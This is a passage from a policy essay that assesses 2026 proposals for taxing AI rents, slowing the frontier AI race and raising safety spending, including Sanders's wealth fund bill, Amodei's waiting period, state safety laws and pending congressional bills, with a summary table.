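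Del Rio and Howlett (2013) make a more basic criticism in *Beyond the “Tinbergen Rule” in Policy Design*. They take the rule to recommend one tool for each goal, and consider it of little use except in the simplest cases. Policies interact, so two tools that each achieve 1 alone may together achieve more than 2, or less than 1. In AI, for example, a levy adds nothing to the slowdown if a legal limit already holds research below the pace the levy would produce. Governments also seldom design their policies together, and usually add new measures to old ones.

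This is a fair objection to matching tools and goals one by one, but a weaker one against Tinbergen's algebra, which already allows for such overlapping effects. Del Rio and Howlett also point out that Tinbergen expected governments to use mixtures of tools.

Del Rio and Howlett's criticism of Tinbergen's method is stronger when several governments are involved, because the method starts from one agreed list of targets. A country with many AI companies may want faster development while its neighbour wants a slowdown. If both depend on the same few developers, no number of instruments can give each country the pace it wants, so they have to bargain over the target first. Del Rio and Howlett expect political bargaining to matter more than technical analysis in such cases.

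### What can a government measure?

The comparison with environmental policy fails because the risk from AI is harder to measure. Coal power in Fischer and Newell's model emits 0.96 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and gas power emits 0.42, so a regulator can charge a power station for its emissions based on the fuel it burns. Regulators have no similar way to measure how much a training run adds to the risk of catastrophe. Two models could use the same chips for the same number of hours, and only one of them might be dangerous.

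AI policy therefore has no equivalent of the emissions price, the instrument that performed best alone. A compute levy is more like the tax on fossil electricity, which costs 61 percent more than an emissions price, partly because it taxes coal and gas at the same rate. The levy may be even less well targeted, since it also falls on the computing power that developers use to make models safer, whereas the fossil electricity tax exempts wind farms.

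Safety effort is just as hard to measure. A regulator can see what a developer labels as safety spending, but not how much of it reduces danger. Successful wind power research makes electricity cheaper, but the only sign of successful safety research may be that no disaster happens. A lucky developer that did no safety research would have the same record.

Poor measurement also makes it hard to tell whether a single instrument is good enough. Parry and Small could draw on many studies of drivers, accidents and fuel prices. When they varied their main assumptions at random 1,000 times, the best American fuel tax was below the actual rate in only about 1 percent of cases. They could therefore be fairly confident that the existing tax was too low, even though they didn't know exactly what the best rate was. Nobody has comparable evidence on how AI developers respond to a levy or how much danger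 a slower pace would remove.

Profits and computing power are easier to measure than safety, at least with access to company records. A government with limited staff could therefore keep its taxes simple and use more of its experts to test models and inspect safety work. Without those inspections, it couldn't tell whether a safety credit or a lower tax rate had improved safety.

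## Which targets do the proposals of 2026 cover?

None of the main American proposals of 2026 would collect AI rents, slow the race and raise safety spending together. As of December 5, 2026, the only new binding rules for frontier developers in the United States are state safety laws, which mostly require companies to publish information. No law limits the pace of research, and no new tax applies to AI rents.

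### Proposals to share the rents

Senator Bernie Sanders has the largest plan for AI rents. His bill's one-time tax would take 50 percent of the equity of the biggest AI companies, and new companies would owe it once they grew large enough (*American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*). The threshold is $200 million in annual sales, and companies would pay in shares (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). According to The Center Square, Sanders estimates that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Paying $1,000 each to 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, or about 5 percent of the fund.

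Sanders wants to tax stock because it is "far more valuable" than profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. This makes sense while developers are losing money. A company's share price also reflects the profits it books abroad, so shifting profits to a low-tax country wouldn't reduce the tax.

However, this is not a rent tax, because the government would take half the shares without paying any of the costs. As with the free 40 percent stake in the earlier example, investors who expected the tax would abandon some worthwhile projects. The threshold would also give companies just below it a reason to hold down their sales. If a company worth $4 billion had sales of $199 million, another $2 million in sales would cost its shareholders $2 billion.

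Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from leading AI companies to help workers. *Kelly Releases AI for America*, from his office, presents the fund as a way to pay for AI's effects on jobs and energy. Akin's *Sen. Kelly Unveils “AI for America” Plan* (2025) describes the September 2025 plan as a policy blueprint and gives no tax rate or base, so it isn't clear how much of the money would come from rents.

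OpenAI published its own policy paper in April 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for a new deal between AI companies and society. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), the advocate Nathan Calvin praised the paper's concrete ideas of auditing, incident reporting and legal restrictions on certain uses of AI. These would do more for safety than for revenue. OpenAI later held talks about giving the government a 5 percent stake, which concerned rents more directly, though the stake is a tenth of the share Sanders wants.

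### Proposals to slow the race

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would have five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of frontier development. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

The speed limit would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

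A 60-day wait slows research by less than 60 days because the lab can keep working with its previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 50 percent faster. In 60 days with the old model, the lab does as much work as it would in 40 days with the new one, so it loses 20 days. Over six generations, it loses 120 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar figure using a detailed model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people. In that model, a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain a year or two. If each extra day of waiting kept adding about two days of delay, a one-year delay would require a wait of roughly six months.

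The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that even the full plan would slow AI development far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the only safe choice is to stop. By the estimates above, Anthropic's 14 days would test the idea more than they would slow development. The test could still be useful, because regulators would need to learn whether they can verify how a lab uses a model internally.

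Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested a different limit on the same day. They want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the two men don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. The education writer Stephen Downes concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that this amounts to no limits.

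OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is calculated as

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of the correct next token)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a capability limit would set a minimum. But a lab could stay above the minimum and still make its model more capable through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan made this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and added that the measure is easy to game.

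State politicians have also called for an agreement between labs. An appeal published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked all frontier labs to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. It described the framework as an addition to government action, not a replacement.

### Proposals to improve safety

In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight of their most advanced models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has no legal force, though Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that it is "morally binding". The journalist Zachary Basu summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"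 crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House is considering whether to make the commitments law, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Three states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

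These laws make safety work more visible but don't require developers to spend any particular amount on it. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, an amount OpenAI earned about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

Amodei supported all three laws but argued in June that it was time to go beyond transparency. He wants the government to test frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft.

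### Bills that combine instruments

Three bills in Congress resemble this approach. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a draft that Representative Lori Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte in June would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

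Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the weakest of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model, which is close to the combination of testing and approval that worked well in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. But approval for release does little to slow a lab that uses an unreleased model for its own research. Amodei's waiting period addresses that use.

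The SAFE AI Act draft covers safety and pace. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the whole takeoff in Gan's baseline scenario.

The table shows where each proposal stood on December 5, 2026.

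| Proposal | What it sets | Main target | Likely strength | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's wealth fund bill | One-time tax of 50% of equity | Rents | Very strong, but discourages new companies | Bill, not law |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from AI companies | Rents | Depends on the rate and base | Blueprint from 2025 |
| OpenAI's April policy paper | Ideas on auditing, incident reporting and restricting certain uses of AI | Mostly safety | Weak | Company proposal |
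| Amodei's plan | 60-to-90-day wait, plus testing and evaluators | Pace and safety | About four months' delay from a 60-day wait | Company proposal; Anthropic waits 14 days voluntarily |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Capability thresholds tied to safeguards | Pace and safety | Unknown until someone sets a threshold | Company proposal |
| White House Accord | Controls, audits and board oversight | Safety | Modest | Signed, not legally binding |
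| California SB 53 | Duty to publish frameworks and report incidents | Safety | Modest | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster reporting | Safety | Modest | Law, effective January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual audits from 2028 | Safety | Moderate once audits begin | Law, effective January 2027 |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators, liability and power to limit pace | Safety and pace | Potentially strong, but slow to start | Discussion draft |
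| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Safety | Strong for released models | Proposed, not law |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and power to block models | Safety | Moderate | Proposed, not law |

Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will have to start again in the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift, which could help bills that the current majority opposes.

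### What is missing?

Pace is the least covered target. Only developers' own promises restrain it, and Anthropic can drop its 14-day wait at any time. Rents are slightly better covered, because the ordinary corporate tax will collect part of any large profit.

The 2026 proposals include more instruments for safety than for rents or racing, but these address only two of the three causes of underinvestment. Liability under the SAFE AI Act would make developers pay for harm to others, and approval under the MONITOR Act could block a model that might cause more damage than its developer could pay for. Neither would reward a developer for safety research that its rivals can copy. A tax credit or public grants could, but none of the three bills is known to include either.

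Two proposals use one instrument for two targets. Sanders says his bill would give Americans a share of the wealth and the ability to "slow it down" (Office of Senator Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The tax would do little to slow the race, because it takes the same share from winners and losers. The public's votes as a shareholder might do more, because an owner of half of every lab gains nothing when one lab beats another and would have good reason to make them all slow down.

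But the same owner would lose money if slower development reduced share prices. A 10 percent fall would cost a $7 trillion fund $700 billion, or about two years of dividends. The votes are a separate instrument from the tax, and a government that wanted to use them against racing would have to protect its voting decisions from pressure to raise dividends.

Under Altman and Brockman's thresholds, a lab that develops better safeguards may go faster, much like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model that keep pace with safety knowledge. The thresholds reward safety research, but they would not give society extra time if the safeguards worked better in tests than in practice. A government that wanted more time regardless of the test results would need a separate limit.

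Anthropic comes closest to addressing all three targets, though its proposals are spread across several documents. Along with mandatory testing, it has proposed capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei's November plan added limits on pace. But capital accounts and wage insurance are spending programs that would still need a tax to fund them. Congress could cover more of the three targets by passing the SAFE AI Act with a rent tax, preferably one that, unlike Sanders's, shares developers' costs.

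### Objections and replies

Critics of Amodei's plan suspect that it would help Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Karpf responded to Amodei's first essay on the subject in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

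Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The details of his plan are a better reply to the concern about capture. Anthropic's own waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a law written the same way would hold back the leader and help its rivals catch up. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance with regulation to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports him on both points, despite considering Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. That concern is still reasonable for testing and audits, which cost small developers more in proportion to their revenue.

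It applies more strongly to a governance plan that OpenAI published in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan described how to override state laws in much more detail than how to measure dangerous capabilities or who would assess them. If Congress adopted the override first, it would remove the only binding safety rules before their replacements worked.

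Opponents of the Sanders bill say it would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI development abroad. Sanders replies that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public deserves a share. This fairness argument doesn't address the concern about development moving abroad. A company can't easily escape a tax on shares it has already issued, but a start-up could incorporate in another country before it reached the threshold.

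Slowing the race raises a similar worry about China. Amodei answers that the United States can restrain China in other ways, such as export controls on chips, and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That answer is convincing for a delay of four months, but less so for the years that Gan's common rule would require.

Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* describes Kelly's fund as relying on taxes on large companies that develop or use AI, and contrasts it with Democrats' earlier focus on regulation. Kelly argues that AI companies should help pay for the unemployment and higher electricity bills that AI may cause. This justifies a contribution from the companies that profit most, but it is a weaker reason to tax a hospital or factory that uses AI. Such a tax would discourage useful purchases whether or not anyone was earning rents.

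### Who would set each instrument?

The proposals would give the instruments to different bodies. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the Sanders fund, and the Commerce Department's new regulator would handle testing, approval and, under the SAFE AI Act, limits on pace. State authorities would keep enforcing their own laws. A rent tax would naturally fall to the Treasury, and safety grants to a science agency.

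Mundell's principle suggests leaving pace to the Commerce regulator and revenue to the commission or the Treasury, since each would then control the instrument best suited to its target. But the Commerce Department is not an ideal choice because it also promotes American business, and the regulator would need some independence to slow one of the country's most valuable industries.

No sponsor has made coordination between these bodies central to a plan. The bodies could manage without a joint committee if their instruments had small side effects, but they would need to share information. For example, the Treasury would need to know about a planned limit on research before it forecast AI revenue, and whoever funded safety research would need to know which missing safeguards were holding up approvals. Congress could require the regulator to publish the planned limits and the missing safeguards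 each year, with confidential details removed.
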